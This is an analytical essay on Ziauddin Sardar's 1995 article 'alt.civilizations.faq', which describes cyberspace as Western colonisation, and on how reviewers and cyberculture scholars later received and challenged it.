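# Ziauddin Sardar's 1995 essay on cyberspace as "the darker side of the West"

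## Sardar and the idea of cyberspace in 1995

*alt.civilizations.faq* (1995), subtitled "Cyberspace as the darker side of the West", is an essay by the British-Pakistani writer Ziauddin Sardar. "Cyberspace" was the 1990s word for the Internet, commercial online services and virtual reality, imagined together as a place one could enter. The word came from science fiction and became famous through William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984). By the mid-1990s, politicians and software companies were using it for things that existed or that they expected to exist soon. Many of them described cyberspace as a new frontier, and Sardar took the comparison seriously. He argued that the West was settling cyberspace as it had once settled the Americas, and was taking its old prejudices along.

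In 1995 Sardar was in his early forties and had been writing about Islam, science and the future for almost two decades. He was born in Dipalpur in the Pakistani Punjab and grew up in London, where he studied physics and then information science at City University. He worked for five years at a university in Jeddah and reported on the Middle East for *Nature* and *New Scientist*. In 1987 he moved to Kuala Lumpur to advise Anwar Ibrahim, then Malaysia's education minister, and two of the press cuttings used in the 1995 essay come from a Kuala Lumpur newspaper. He also knew computing professionally, having published two books in 1988 on information systems in the Muslim world. *Barbaric Others* (1993), subtitled "A Manifesto on Western Racism", is closer to the essay's theme. He wrote it with Merryl Wyn Davies and the Indian social theorist Ashis Nandy, and he cites it in 1995 on what the European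 voyages of discovery did to the people they reached.

### Three stages of domination

Sardar had published the theory behind the essay two years earlier in the same journal, *Futures*. In *Do Not Adjust Your Mind* (1993), he reviewed four books, including Timothy Mitchell's study of colonial Egypt and Christopher Norris's attack on postmodern responses to the Gulf War, and drew a single history from them. In his account, colonialism occupied the land of non-Western peoples, and then modernity, by which he meant the programme of development and Westernisation that followed formal empire, occupied their minds. Postmodernism, the school of thought that treats every account of reality as a construction, "now moves in to occupy their total reality".

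Sardar's argument depends on the concepts of the Other and projection. In postcolonial writing, the Other means the people against whom a culture defines itself and whom it describes through its own fears and desires. The culture arrives at this description by projection, attributing to others the traits it fears or denies in itself. Sardar held that the West had done this to whole civilisations. Europeans called Muslims licentious, fanatical and violent, and he wrote in 1995 that these were the traits of the men who went out to rule them. He called the result "knowledgeable ignorance", an image that its makers knew was false but created anyway, because it gave them a reason to govern.

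Sardar named five Western habits that persist through all three stages: representation, duality, control, instrumentalism and the gaze. Mitchell's Egyptian material shows what he meant by representation. Herman Melville, visiting Cairo and Constantinople in the 1850s, complained that the streets had no plan, names or numbers. Sardar argued that to colonise such a city, Europeans first had to turn it into something they could read, with a map and a point of view. At the Paris exhibition of 1889 they went further and built a replica of a Cairo street, with dirty paint on the walls and donkeys brought over from Cairo. Egyptian visitors noticed that the donkey rides cost real money, and that Paris outside the gates looked arranged for viewing in much the same way as the exhibition.

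Europeans then use duality to divide whatever they have represented into a superior and an inferior half. Colonisers held that the inferior half needed Christianity and civilisation. Under modernity, the inferior half came to be seen as behind, so that the present of a "traditional" society was merely the West's past and development plans would help it catch up.

The third stage, postmodernism, is the surprising one, since postmodernists generally thought of themselves as enemies of Western certainty. Sardar had two replies. The American writer Walter Truett Anderson had described a world in which everybody must select a reality from many on offer, and Sardar pointed out that the billion people who lacked food, clothes or shelter had no such choice. He also argued that if all interpretation is misinterpretation, a colonised people has no true account of itself with which to correct the coloniser's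 picture, so that picture remains in place.

That second reply is a good one, and a reader can accept it without the larger scheme, which is harder to test. Sardar treats "the West" as one person with one psychology over several centuries, and the postmodernism he criticizes is largely that of Anderson and the French theorist Jean Baudrillard. Still, the scheme explains why he was ready for cyberspace. He had already described a series of conquests, each less material than the one before, and in 1995 he added cyberspace to it.

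### The Internet of 1995

The Internet Sardar wrote about was mostly text, and people at home reached it over a telephone line. Much of its public conversation took place on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, or newsgroups, where users posted messages for anyone to read and answer. Bulletin boards were smaller and privately owned, and a system operator, or "sysop", could delete messages and shut people out. One of the oldest and best known was the WELL, set up by the founders of the hippie journal *Whole Earth Review*. The World Wide Web was young, and when Sardar discussed it he was mainly thinking of students' home pages and "surfing" from link to link. Companies such as CompuServe and Apple also sold online services. Sardar reported that CompuServe greeted its customers with an invitation to a "Shopping Mall".

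The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, had supported the internet's backbone, the long-distance trunk that joined smaller networks together. By Sardar's account, the agency had now handed management of the backbone to three commercial carriers, Sprint, Ameritech and Pacific Bell. He called them modern equivalents of the East India Company and predicted that access, which the government-funded networks had offered free, would be sold as a product.

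The essay's title is a joke for people who used Usenet. Newsgroup names ran from the general to the particular, with dots between the words, and the prefix "alt.", short for "alternative", marked the loosest part of the system, where users could start a group on almost anything. Sardar parodies the practice by imagining "alt.accounts", an instant community of the world's accountants, with "alt.accounts.spreadsheets" as a sub-community. Regulars compiled a FAQ, or list of frequently asked questions, so that newcomers would stop asking the same things. The title thus presents the essay as the beginner's guide to a newsgroup about civilisations, in the plural. The prefix also connects the title to the "darker side" of the subtitle, since some sixty groups with names beginning "alt.sex." gave Sardar much of his material for it.

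### The case for the new frontier

Sardar's main target was *Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994), a manifesto written on behalf of the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a Washington research organisation that Sardar describes as right-wing. Its four principal contributors were Esther Dyson, George Gilder, George Keyworth and the futurist Alvin Toffler. It used Toffler's scheme of history, in which wealth comes from land and farm labour in a First Wave economy, from machines and massed workers in a Second Wave economy, and from knowledge in the Third Wave, which was then beginning. They located this knowledge in cyberspace, which existed wherever there were telephone wires, cables or electromagnetic waves. The Internet was only a tiny part of it. They put the Internet at 2.2 million computers in 135 countries and its growth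 at 10 to 15 per cent a month, a rate that multiplies a network three to five times in a year.

The economic reasoning, which Sardar mostly passes over, is that information can go to everyone at almost no extra cost, whereas wheat that one person eats is gone. Computers also make variety cheap, so a producer no longer has to sell the same thing to millions of people to make a profit. Institutions that depend on standardisation, such as the television network and the central bureaucracy, lose their advantage, and individuals regain the freedom they had to give up in mass society. They also gain company in "electronic neighborhoods" based on shared interests instead of geography.

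Dyson and colleagues wanted government to define property rights in cyberspace, favour private ownership, and replace price regulation of telecommunications with antitrust law. They thought a Third Wave government might be smaller by half or more. But they said that getting the state out of the way would not be enough. They also worried about a gap between the "knowledge-rich and knowledge-poor", and hoped a joint network of cable and telephone companies would narrow it.

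Frontier language runs through the whole document. It describes the spirit of cyberspace as that of the ancient mariners and of the pioneers who tamed the continent, and calls cyberspace "the latest American frontier". It presents this new territory as having no rules, "just as there were no rules on the American continent in 1620". In fact, every society already living there had rules. The error matters to the argument because if land has no law and no owners, somebody may assign title to it, and the four considered assigning title perhaps the most urgent job in information policy.

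The most famous comparison came from John Perry Barlow, a Wyoming rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a group that campaigns for free expression and privacy online. He was writing about virtual reality (VR), a computer-generated three-dimensional world that a user enters through special equipment. His essay, which the EFF keeps online as *Virtual Reality and the Pioneers of Cyberspace*, describes his trying a prototype at the software company Autodesk in California. Goggles put a small video screen in front of each eye, a magnetic sensor followed his head, and a glove threaded with optical fibres turned his hand movements into commands. The essay begins, "Suddenly I don't have a body anymore". Jaron Lanier, who ran a rival firm, told Barlow that VR was the biggest thing since the Moon landing. Barlow guessed that Columbus was the last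 person to have seen "so much usable and unclaimed real estate (or unreal estate)".

Barlow's piece first ran in the summer 1990 issue of the magazine *Mondo 2000*, under a cover line about a rush to colonise cyberspace. It is more self-aware than Sardar's quotation from it suggests. Barlow expected the big computer companies to behave like the Union Pacific Railroad, letting the pioneers die on the frontier before arriving to claim it, and remarked that people tend to fill the gap between virtual reality's power and its vagueness with ideology. He was also writing about VR goggles and gloves, whereas in Sardar's essay the Columbus line reads as a statement about cyberspace in general.

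Howard Rheingold, an American writer, made the social half of the enthusiasts' case. In *Virtual Reality* (1991) he presented his research as an "odyssey to the outposts of a new scientific frontier", though in the same sentence he anticipated, with less obvious optimism, reality as a "manufactured and metered commodity". *The Virtual Community* (1993) was about people who met on networks. As Sardar summarises the forecast, online communities would bloom like wild flowers and each person would choose which to join. The idea was appealing because people rarely choose their neighbours, but on a newsgroup or a bulletin board they could find one another across distance, time zones and differences of status.

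### Turner's thesis and the first critics

The frontier metaphor describes a new technology as unclaimed land, open to explorers and settlers. Americans already had a theory of the frontier, which the historian Frederick Jackson Turner set out in 1893 in "The Significance of the Frontier in American History". He argued that the westward advance of settlement into "free land" had formed the national character, because repeated contact with simple conditions made Americans inventive, individualistic, democratic and impatient of restraint. The frontier had closed by then, and Turner feared for the qualities it had produced. By 1910 he had found a successor to the frontier in science, whose "new ideal of conquest" would need the test tube and the microscope in place of the axe and the rifle. The Magna Carta thus repeated a move Turner had made some eighty years earlier. It also repeated his oversight,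 since people already lived on Turner's "free" land, as they did on Barlow's "unclaimed" real estate.

Critics had begun to say so before Sardar did. Chris Chesher's article "Colonizing Virtual Reality", in the online journal *Cultronix*, examined how promoters had talked about VR between 1984 and 1992. *Due Monday October 3rd*, a page for a course that set the article as reading, dates it to 1994 and lists some of the tropes it covers: the frontier myth, the sense of making history, inevitability, and arrival from the margins. Sardar took two points from Chesher. The first was that the technology had grown out of a culture, and had not sprung "from nowhere" out of one inventor's mind. The second was that its builders often spoke of a moral duty to fulfil a historic destiny and likened themselves to the white colonisers of North America. The second point is more useful to Sardar because it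 shows that the people he is criticising made the colonial comparison themselves.

The closest precedent is *Nintendo® and New World Travel Writing* (Fuller and Jenkins, 1995), a conversation between a scholar of Renaissance voyages and a scholar of popular culture. It argues that video games share a structure with the narratives of Columbus, Walter Raleigh and John Smith. Both begin with a goal, such as a kidnapped princess or a city of gold, which then mostly drops out of the story. The rest is movement through one space after another, and it usually ends because something has run out, whether food, the sailing season or the game character's strength. Jenkins watched his son play and saw a colonist bringing a harsh new world under symbolic control.

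Mary Fuller asked why technologists were invoking Columbus just as the five-hundredth anniversary of his landfall was exposing him to sustained criticism. She suggested that virtual worlds let people repeat the encounter with America "without guilt", since the others they meet there are either software or fellow players whom virtual weapons cannot hurt. She offered this as speculation and left open whether VR really has no victims. Sardar quotes the passage at length and argues that VR does have victims.

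Sardar made less use of the dialogue's ending. Nintendo is a Japanese company, and by the close of 1990 one American home in three owned its system. Jenkins concluded that a model in which cultural power flows only from West to East could not account for this, and asked who in the new New World was the coloniser and who the colonist. Sardar had written in 1993 that cultural products travel "strictly one way", from the West to the Third World. Japan was not part of the Third World, so the example does not refute him outright, but it is hard to reconcile with his further claim that the global stage belongs to the West alone. The 1995 essay treats Nintendo's games as Western voyages of discovery and does not mention where they were made.

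Sardar's essay came out in September 1995 in *Futures*, volume 27, number 7, on pages 777 to 794. He reprinted it the following year in *Cyberfutures* (1996), a collection of critical essays that he edited with the philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz.

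## What the essay argues

Sardar argues that Western society has filled cyberspace with its own fears and desires, and now has to live with them. This claim connects his discussions of colonisation, then of shopping, boredom and community online, and finally of the body. The essay is a polemic in which nearly every heading is a joke, and he repeats his main points.

### Colonisation

Sardar argues that Western conquest always follows the same sequence. First, a desire for wealth leads people to develop new technologies of subjugation. The West uses these to take a territory, then hands it to business "to loot". Its worst people go out to govern the territory, and they describe the inhabitants in terms of everything the West fears about itself. His examples are Columbus, the conquest of the Muslim world, the English and Dutch East India Companies and the American gold rush. When the land ran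 out, the West moved on to minds and then to other people's sense of reality, as he had argued in 1993. Other planets were too expensive to colonise, so the West had to manufacture its next territory, cyberspace.

The sequence makes conquest look more orderly than it was. In the dialogue with Jenkins that Sardar quotes, Fuller found more "incompetence, failure, and incomprehension" than mastery in most of England's early voyages and settlements.

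Sardar is more careful about the frontier. Citing Henry Nash Smith's study of the American West as a myth, he argues that people start to celebrate a frontier only after somebody has secured control of it. Settlers drawn by the myth then do the work. They set out feeling free, but by exploring, fencing and fighting they extend the power of the people who already run things. Sardar recalls the line associated with John Wayne about a man doing what he's got to do, and remarks that what such men did always suited the civilisation they came from. Fuller's material offers some support for this. English promoters advertised America as a place where a young man could win land with his own hands, but they also valued it as somewhere to send heterodox ministers and "masterless men", whom backbreaking work would teach to conform.

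Sardar's parallel with colonisation requires that someone controlled cyberspace before its settlers arrived, and he says it was the armed forces. By his account, the US military developed the Internet as a means of communication that would survive a nuclear war, and VR began as a cheap, safe way to train pilots. The defence industry then looked for other uses that would pay back its investment. His example is the Battle Tech Center, which opened in Chicago in 1990. Customers sat at consoles with a throttle, floor pedals and weapon triggers, and fought other teams in a game based on the army's networked tank simulators. Commercial carriers later took over the Internet's backbone, and he compares them to the East India Company because in each case a central government had licensed a monopoly to open up new territory. The comparison of licences is fair, but the East India Company also had an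 army and ruled millions of people, and Sardar names no similar power held by the carriers.

Fuller had asked whether VR, unlike the conquest of America, really had no victims. Sardar replies that it has two sets of them. The first is colonised peoples, whose history is rewritten when people describe cyberspace as a frontier. If Columbus and Drake were no worse than the pioneers of cyberspace, the reasoning goes, then they did good, and the descendants of the people they conquered should be grateful and have only themselves to blame for their present misery. The second is people killed by bombs, since the "dress rehearsal" for the smart bombs of the Gulf War took place in simulators. This second reply answers Fuller's question directly, because she had asked about harm to "real bodies" other than the users' own. The first concerns harm done by the way people talk about cyberspace, which they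 could change without giving up the technology.

He has a more concrete example of lost history in the Archive of the Indies in Seville, which holds hundreds of thousands of decrees, letters, maps and petitions from Indian chiefs, all from Spain's American empire. Archivists were copying the collection on to optical discs. Researchers would be able to clean a page on the screen, removing stains, smoothing creases and changing colours. The critic Jorinde Seijdel, writing in the journal *Mediamatic*, thought this gave a guilty episode "a false air of innocence" while the originals disappeared from reach. (The copy on Sardar's website has lost the marks around block quotations, so Seijdel's words look like his, and from number 42 its list of notes runs one behind the text.)

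Sardar generalises from this to the "museumization" of the world. Once a culture exists as a digital copy that anybody can open at home, the copy comes to seem more real than the people. Outsiders can then manipulate the culture's future as well as its past, and he imagines them offering to run a simulation of its "best options for survival". He adds that CD-ROM encyclopaedias such as Microsoft's *Encarta* were repackaging the old story of Western greatness just when Third World scholars had gained some space in conventional academic fields.

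Sardar makes a large leap from Seville to the rest of the world. Removing a stain from a chief's petition does not change what he asked for, and a disc can reach his descendants as well as armchair voyeurs. L'Internationale Online's *Decolonising Archives* partly agrees with Sardar, warning that thoughtless mass digitisation can confirm established Western narratives and treat colonised archives as a mere supplement to them. But it also sees digitisation as a possible "decolonial tool", depending on how people search and arrange the material, which Sardar does not allow for.

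Sardar ends this part with the reversal in the essay's subtitle. Europeans projected their violence and lust onto the natives of earlier colonies, but cyberspace had only settlers, so the projection now "bounces back" on the West. His evidence comes largely from Usenet, where men posted detailed fantasies of sexual violence against women and children, and from a message that passed on bomb-making instructions hours after the Oklahoma City bombing. Sardar says these are the sort of men the Empire once shipped off to the colonies, so they fill the place in his sequence reserved for the West's worst elements.

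Sardar documents the promoters' colonial language and the transfer of the network from government to business, but he only asserts that a civilisation's hunger for territory brought cyberspace about. Fred Turner's *Cyberspace as the New Frontier* gives a smaller and more testable cause for the language: the deliberate efforts of computer makers, software developers, consultants and academics. Sardar also does not show that the Usenet posts reveal the mind of the West as well as something about the men who wrote them, since he does not try to count these men or compare them with users elsewhere.

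### Consumption and community

Sardar expected that cyberspace, once handed over to business, would be used for selling. The bank, the post office, the library, the job centre and the newspaper would vanish into a single box in the living room, where people would stay and shop. He also listed what it cost him to go online without an institution to pay for it: £2,000 for a computer that would be useless in two years, £180 a year to the Internet provider and about £500 in telephone bills. That sum, he says, would feed a family of four in Bangladesh for a year. Enthusiasts replied that computers were getting cheaper. Sardar argues properly here, because he starts from a premise they share, that the price of computing power halves every two years. He points out that manufacturers discontinue a model once its price falls, and that new software will not run on the old one, so buyers get more power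 but still have to spend as much to get online.

Sardar rightly observes that people who want a piece of information use the Net's search tools to go straight to it, while surfers keep moving from link to link. He concludes that surfers want relief from boredom. He calls boredom a peculiarity of Western culture, which he says has lost the shared goals that once gave life direction and has an attention span of about five seconds. He then describes a progression from discrete data to information, knowledge and wisdom, and claims that people are moving back towards data. Hypertext, he says, bombards them with text, sound and video in no logical order, until the mind stops putting things together and the self becomes "a code of information". He supports this claim with no evidence about how people read or what they remember afterwards.

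The best argued part of the essay is its case against virtual community, which starts from a newspaper article by the political philosopher John Gray. Gray argues that people are shaped by things they did not choose, such as an accent, the friends they happened to make and the burdens they had to learn to bear. Virtual community promises the benefits of living together without these burdens. Sardar explains why the burdens matter. Neighbours have to worry about one another because they will still be there tomorrow, but a user in cyberspace can shut people off with a click and go elsewhere, and so owes them nothing. He adds that being able to leave so easily lets white users avoid the mixture of races they would meet in a real town. Ethnic newsgroups exist, but only people from the same background read them.

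Gray went further and said that cyberspace offered no way to forge the solidarities that sustain people in difficult times. John Perry Barlow had already described an exception in a 1995 essay for the magazine *Utne Reader*. He had grown up in Pinedale, Wyoming, and had tried for years to keep the family ranch because he thought such places were humanity's spiritual home. Then the woman he meant to spend his life with died. Apart from his daughters, nobody from Pinedale had ever met her. In *Sharing grief in cyberspace*, an extract from the same essay, Barlow (1995) wrote of finding "very real solace" online. One man's experience cannot show that such ties last, but it is evidence against the claim that they are impossible.

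Sardar also quotes a letter in the same magazine from a subscriber who had resigned from the WELL. The subscriber had asked members to move jokes about sex with small children somewhere less public, and had received insults and a lecture from Howard Rheingold on the First Amendment. The letter illustrates both halves of Sardar's argument, since other members behaved dreadfully and the subscriber could simply leave.

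Politicians of both American parties were promising that networks would also repair democracy. Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, foresaw a "virtual Congress", and Ross Perot wanted citizens to vote by push-button in electronic town halls. Sardar calls this "lynch law", because a just law has to balance the needs of everybody in a community, which takes discussion and time, and an instant poll allows for neither. He also objects that governments mostly do what they have already decided to do, and that if public feedback could change their minds, opinion polls would already have done so. But he then contradicts this second objection by quoting *Time* magazine on a Washington so sensitive to public opinion that it passes dubious laws on impulse. The contradiction does not affect his first objection, which does not depend on how closely politicians listen to the public.

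Sardar's last worry in this part is the power of system operators. They could delete messages, shut people out and watch everything users did, and on large networks they could intercept private e-mail and read or reroute it. He asks who could hold so much power without being corrupted. He also fears for "common carriage", the principle that protected free speech on communications networks, because private carriers had no particular reason to care about it. Operators did have these powers, but Sardar leaps from what an operator could do to a "threat of total organization" over everyone.

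### The body

The essay opens with Richard Pepin's *Hologram Man*, which Sardar considers a third-rate film but a first-class diagnosis. A policeman named Decoda arrests a terrorist, Slash Gallagher, who is sentenced to "holographic stasis," in which his jailers turn his body into a hologram and store his mind in a computer for reprogramming. Slash's gang frees him by hacking but destroys his body. He pours an artificial skin over himself, walks through walls and changes his identity at will, and Decoda has to become a hologram too to beat him. Sardar takes the pair as two faces of the West, with Decoda as the enforcer of universal law and Slash as the violent mind underneath.

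The film introduces the theme of disembodiment, the wish to treat the self as information that needs no body. Sardar finds the same wish in *Neuromancer*. Its hero, Case, is a burnt-out computer wizard who feels ecstasy only in cyberspace and finds ordinary life dull and artificial. When he loses his access, he feels trapped in the "meat" of his body, as if after the Fall. Sardar presents this escape from the body as what Western man wants. Gibson seems to have been less keen on it, and Sardar himself ends the essay with a phrase from one of Gibson's later novels describing cyberspace as "an infinite cage".

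Sardar argues that VR revives two older uses of the colonies. The colonies gave European men a place to act out sexual fantasies that society at home forbade, and Eastern mysticism consoled those who found Christianity arid. On the mystical side, Timothy Leary, the 1960s advocate of psychedelic drugs, by then thought of VR as an electronic LSD. On the sexual side, Sardar points to *Virtual Valerie*, a CD-ROM featuring a simulated woman. The user takes what he likes and owes her nothing. Sardar makes the same complaint here as he does about virtual community, that Western man wants company, identity, enlightenment and sex without the obligations that normally come with them.

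Sardar contrasts Western man with al-Hallaj, a Sufi, or Muslim mystic, who said "I am the Truth" when asked who he was. Sardar explains that al-Hallaj had reached *fana*, the annihilation of the self in the will of God. Western man also wants to dissolve, but into his own machines. Al-Hallaj sought release from desire through long, hard work within a tradition, while Western man takes a short cut through drugs and gadgets. Because he built the gadgets to satisfy his desires, they lead him back to those desires. Sardar therefore expects the projection to bounce back, since a person who worships something he made finds only himself in it.

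Al-Hallaj is an awkward choice for this otherwise elegant contrast. The authorities in Baghdad executed him in 922, which complicates the picture of a man at home in his tradition. Sardar has also just praised non-Western cultures for directing the mind towards the body, through yoga and Tai Chi, and a mystic who sought to annihilate his self is an odd example of that.

Sardar takes a firmer reason for thinking that VR will disappoint from the philosopher Michael Heim. Heim argued that the makers of a synthetic world know everything in it, and that a person who lives there loses the craving for whatever is new and unpredictable. That may well be true of *Virtual Valerie*, but it hardly applies to a newsgroup, where strangers write whatever they please. Sardar extends several of his arguments about VR to the Internet only by calling both "cyberspace".

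### Lawless or controlled

Sardar calls cyberspace "a space without rules", in which drug traffickers move money beyond the reach of any government. He also says that control over it is already complete and that invisible operators see everything. He recognizes the tension between these claims and answers it with the theory of the frontier, arguing that the anarchy is "ideologically constructed". Under what he calls "decentralized domination", users may indulge themselves as much as they like within limits set by others, and their feeling of freedom keeps them from noticing the limits.

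This holds for the quarrel on the WELL, because if the people in charge of a system can delete a post but leave it up, the resulting disorder is their policy. It does not hold for dirty money. Sardar repeats a forecast from the magazine *Wired* that corrupted currency could destroy the world's markets, and the companies that supposedly control cyberspace would be among the first to suffer.

Sardar's argument has a similar problem with privacy. He quotes with approval the critic Joe Lockard, who mocked a man for writing to *Wired* against the Clipper chip, a US government encryption scheme that would have let officials unlock private messages. The man had compared secure encryption to firearms, as insurance against future tyrants, and Lockard saw an ethos of isolation in this. Some pages later, Sardar warns readers that those who run a network can read their e-mail. Encryption is the obvious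 defence, but Sardar has already endorsed Lockard's mockery of it and suggests no alternative.

### Western man and the Bedouin

Sardar condemns Europeans for reducing whole civilisations to a few lurid traits, and then does the same to "Western man", whom he describes as lonely, violent, bored, oversexed and unable to relate to nature or to his own society. He portrays hackers as socially inadequate and the few women online as mostly bored housewives. He may have meant to treat the West as it has treated others, and much of the essay is clearly meant to be funny. But his portrait of Western man cannot be only a joke, because his theory of projection depends on such a person existing to do the projecting.

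Nothing this figure does could satisfy Sardar, who faults him equally for his dry religion and for the "borrowed gnosis" with which he tries to replace it. *A Self between Other and Ego*, a Times Higher Education review of one of Sardar's later books, contains the same complaint, that Sardar leaves "no moral position open to the West".

Sardar contrasts the bored Westerner with the Bedouin, who can sit in the desert for hours "feeling the ripples of time" and never be bored. The description could have come from a Victorian travel book. Sardar argues that traditional life is so rich in goals and close relationships that boredom does not arise, and also that people in most Third World societies are too busy surviving to be bored. These explanations do not fit together, because a man who can sit in the desert for hours is presumably not too busy.

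Anthropologists have since found plenty of boredom outside the West. In *Egypt in the Future Tense*, Schielke describes young people in rural Egypt in 2008 who talked constantly of *malal*, boredom, and of frustration. According to *Expectation kills. Please do not expect*, a later ethnography of an Egyptian family, he traced the feeling to an awareness of an alternative to monotony rather than to monotony itself. Sardar could reply that the Egyptians' boredom came from the West, since he said that boredom was spreading "like a virus". Musharbash (2007), in *Boredom, Time, and Modernity*, examined that idea at Yuendumu, an Aboriginal settlement in Australia. She accepted, as Sardar did, that boredom has a history and is tied to modernity. But she attributed the boredom at Yuendumu to the residents' own ways of perceiving time and their own dealings with modern life, and so did not treat it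 as a Western import.

Sardar's scheme leaves out people who are neither Western man nor Bedouin. He mentions in brackets that Asian and Pacific Islander households in the United States were more likely than white ones to own a computer, but does not discuss it further. He takes his account of an online wedding in Texas from a Kuala Lumpur newspaper, whose readers evidently had some interest in the Internet. Sardar himself, a Muslim writer with an Internet connection, fits neither type.

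## How reviewers and cyberculture scholars received it

Bryan Pfaffenberger, of the University of Virginia, reviewed *Cyberfutures* in November 1997 for *College & Research Libraries*, a journal for academic librarians. He called Sardar's essay the centrepiece of the collection and enjoyed its vitriol. But he thought the book told readers more about the weaknesses of cultural studies than about the Internet.

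Pfaffenberger objected that Sardar had mistaken a passing phase for a lasting one. About 90 per cent of Internet addresses were then in English-speaking countries, which explained the network's English bias, and he expected the imbalance to shrink quickly. This is a fair answer to Sardar's picture of cyberspace as a settlement of white Americans and Europeans, but it leaves much of the essay unanswered because Sardar says almost nothing about language. His complaints about shopping, boredom and the power of those who run the networks would apply whatever language people used online.

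Pfaffenberger also guessed that the essay would be most welcome to "fundamentalist and totalitarian" Third World regimes, which feared that connectivity would weaken their control. Approval from such regimes would not make Sardar's argument any worse, and they would have had to ignore his warning about the power of system operators.

The objection to Sardar's method is much stronger. In Pfaffenberger's description, the critic assumes that a horrifying structure lies beneath everything Western culture produces, then selects things he has heard about the Internet that seem to reflect it. Pfaffenberger made the same complaint about Vivian Sobchack's chapter, which built a theory of American democracy on two meanings of "franchise", the right to vote and the right to sell goods in a territory. No fact can count against such a method. Sardar treats order online as evidence of control and disorder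 as evidence of a subtler control.

Pfaffenberger added that the contributors, like the enthusiasts they attacked, exaggerated how much the network would change things. He took the essay's last line, which tells readers to prepare for holographic Slashers to stalk the earth, as unintentional comedy. The humor is surely deliberate, since the essay also has the heading "Suicidal twin kills brother by mistake".

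His impatience was not unusual. *Introducing Cyberculture* (2014), a reposted history of the field, describes early popular writing about the Internet as "dystopian rants or utopian raves" and credits several scholars with noticing the pattern. One of them, Jay Kinney, wrote a chapter of *Cyberfutures* himself, as the NOBLE library network's catalogue shows.

### From anthology to online games

The essay also reached students because David Bell and Barbara Kennedy reprinted it in their large 2000 anthology, *The Cybercultures Reader*. The book covered subcultures, cyberbodies, science fiction, and feminist and queer approaches to the Internet. Its contributors included Donna Haraway and the anthropologist Arturo Escobar, who had also written for *Cyberfutures*.

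Few scholars seem to discuss the essay by name at any length. Bills's *Cyberspace and the Territorial Imperative* compares the colonisation of cyberspace with Western empires and the Cold War. It lists the essay among its references but cites Sardar only in a string of names on the "postmodern turn". When Bills discusses how museums turn a living culture into relics, an idea close to Sardar's "museumization", he relies on the historian Benedict Anderson. Anderson also describes a complication that Sardar leaves out, in which anticolonial movements inherited the museums and used them to present a partly fictional antiquity of their own. Sardar's essay also doesn't account for people like the Zapatista rebels in Mexico, whom Bills mentions and who used the Internet to bring a local struggle to an international audience.

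*Terra Nova 2.0* (Gunkel and Gunkel, 2009) made the fullest use of the essay. David Gunkel taught communication in Illinois, and Ann Hetzel Gunkel directed a cultural studies programme in Chicago. Their paper examined massively multiplayer online role-playing games, in which large numbers of people share a simulated world. Its examples included *EverQuest*, *World of Warcraft* and *Second Life*, a world without set goals whose users could lease virtual land.

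The Gunkels found that the frontier metaphor had come back. The economist Edward Castronova insisted that land in *Second Life* really was land, and he wrote up four months in *EverQuest* as the report of a hapless explorer who had got lost and taken notes. Players told another writer, R. V. Kelly, that they owned reprints of Columbus's diaries and Captain Cook's logs. The Gunkels pointed out that critics had dealt with this language more than a decade earlier, naming Chesher, Fuller and Jenkins, Sardar, and their own 1997 article. The list places Sardar among the first critics of "new world" rhetoric, who had little effect on the people they criticised.

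The Gunkels titled their central section "The Darker Side of the West". They argue that the metaphor of a game as a new world encourages people to forget history, because Europeans had idealised America as a place to leave the past behind. They also call the metaphor ethnocentric. Castronova described players as migrants who try a new place, stay if they do well and otherwise go home. That is a reasonable economic account of migration, but it leaves out the people already living in the American West, who would have told the story differently.

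Castronova himself raised the obvious objection that a game has no natives. Many people lived in the Americas when Columbus arrived, he observed, but no human has explored a virtual world before the day it opens. The Gunkels answer that the victims are outside the game. Most of humanity had no access to the technology, so only a privileged minority could choose to move to a better world. Many of those shut out belonged to the same peoples who had suffered from the colonization of the first New World. The Gunkels imagine these people being told that the genocide was a mistake and that this time they have been left out from the start.

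They quote Sardar on the victims of cyberspace to support their argument, but he meant colonised peoples and the dead of the Gulf War, not people without internet access.

The charge of exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the charge of colonisation. If cyberspace is where the West absorbs other cultures, people who lack access are better off without it. If the lack of access harms them, then cyberspace must be worth having, and the remedy is cheaper computers and better telephone lines, which is much what Dyson and colleagues wanted in the Magna Carta. Both charges can hold if the network harms people whether or not they use it. Sardar tries to show this in his discussion of digitised archives, but the Gunkels do not show it in their argument about access.

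By their conclusion, the Gunkels have given up most of Sardar's case. They say the problem lies in the words developers, players and academics have chosen, and that they oppose neither the games nor research on them. They don't propose better words, because any vocabulary has its own history, and ask only that people use this one knowingly. They find the same colonial language among game scholars, who complained that film and literature departments were trying to "colonise" their field.

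Sardar thought frontier language was only a symptom, because the technology itself expressed Western desires. On his account, a company that stopped calling its game a frontier would have changed nothing important. The Gunkels' position is easier to defend because it requires only evidence that people talk this way, and they have a great deal of it. But they also claim that words help make a technology what it is. Their best support is a remark by Gary Gygax, the inventor of *Dungeons & Dragons*, who attributed the game's popularity to the disappearance of real frontiers. The remark shows how one designer understood his game, but not that the metaphor changed what he built.

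### The Internet from India

Pfaffenberger and the Gunkels said little about what people outside the West were doing with the Internet. Ravi Sundaram had already looked at India in *Beyond the Nationalist Panopticon* (1996). He presented the paper at a conference in Madrid that June, and it appeared in October on nettime, a mailing list for critics of Internet culture. He does not cite Sardar, but he thanks Ashis Nandy, Sardar's co-author on *Barbaric Others*, for discussing the subject with him.

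Sundaram considers two familiar Third World criticisms of cyberspace, both of which Sardar had made: that it turns non-Western cultures into museum pieces and that multinational companies dominate it. He finds a good deal of truth in them but calls them limited, because they cannot explain what Indians wanted from the network. He estimates that India had about 120,000 users by 1995, some 100,000 of them on state networks. Newspapers were running about two stories a day on "cyberspace", although users were a tiny share of the population and even in Delhi his own connection failed after twenty minutes on average.

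He explains the appeal partly by the weakness of the West. Wealth seemed to be moving towards Asia, and Western ideas of progress and the nation state had lost much of their authority. The West could therefore appeal as a place to visit on a screen, even though it no longer appealed as a model to obey. The frontier metaphor, common in American writing, was missing from Indian commercial talk. Internet providers told Indian firms that a website would get them past the border, let them compete with Western firms on better terms, and give even small companies worldwide publicity. These sales pitches are weak evidence of what the Web did for those companies, but they do show that not everyone who sold the technology presented it in colonial terms.

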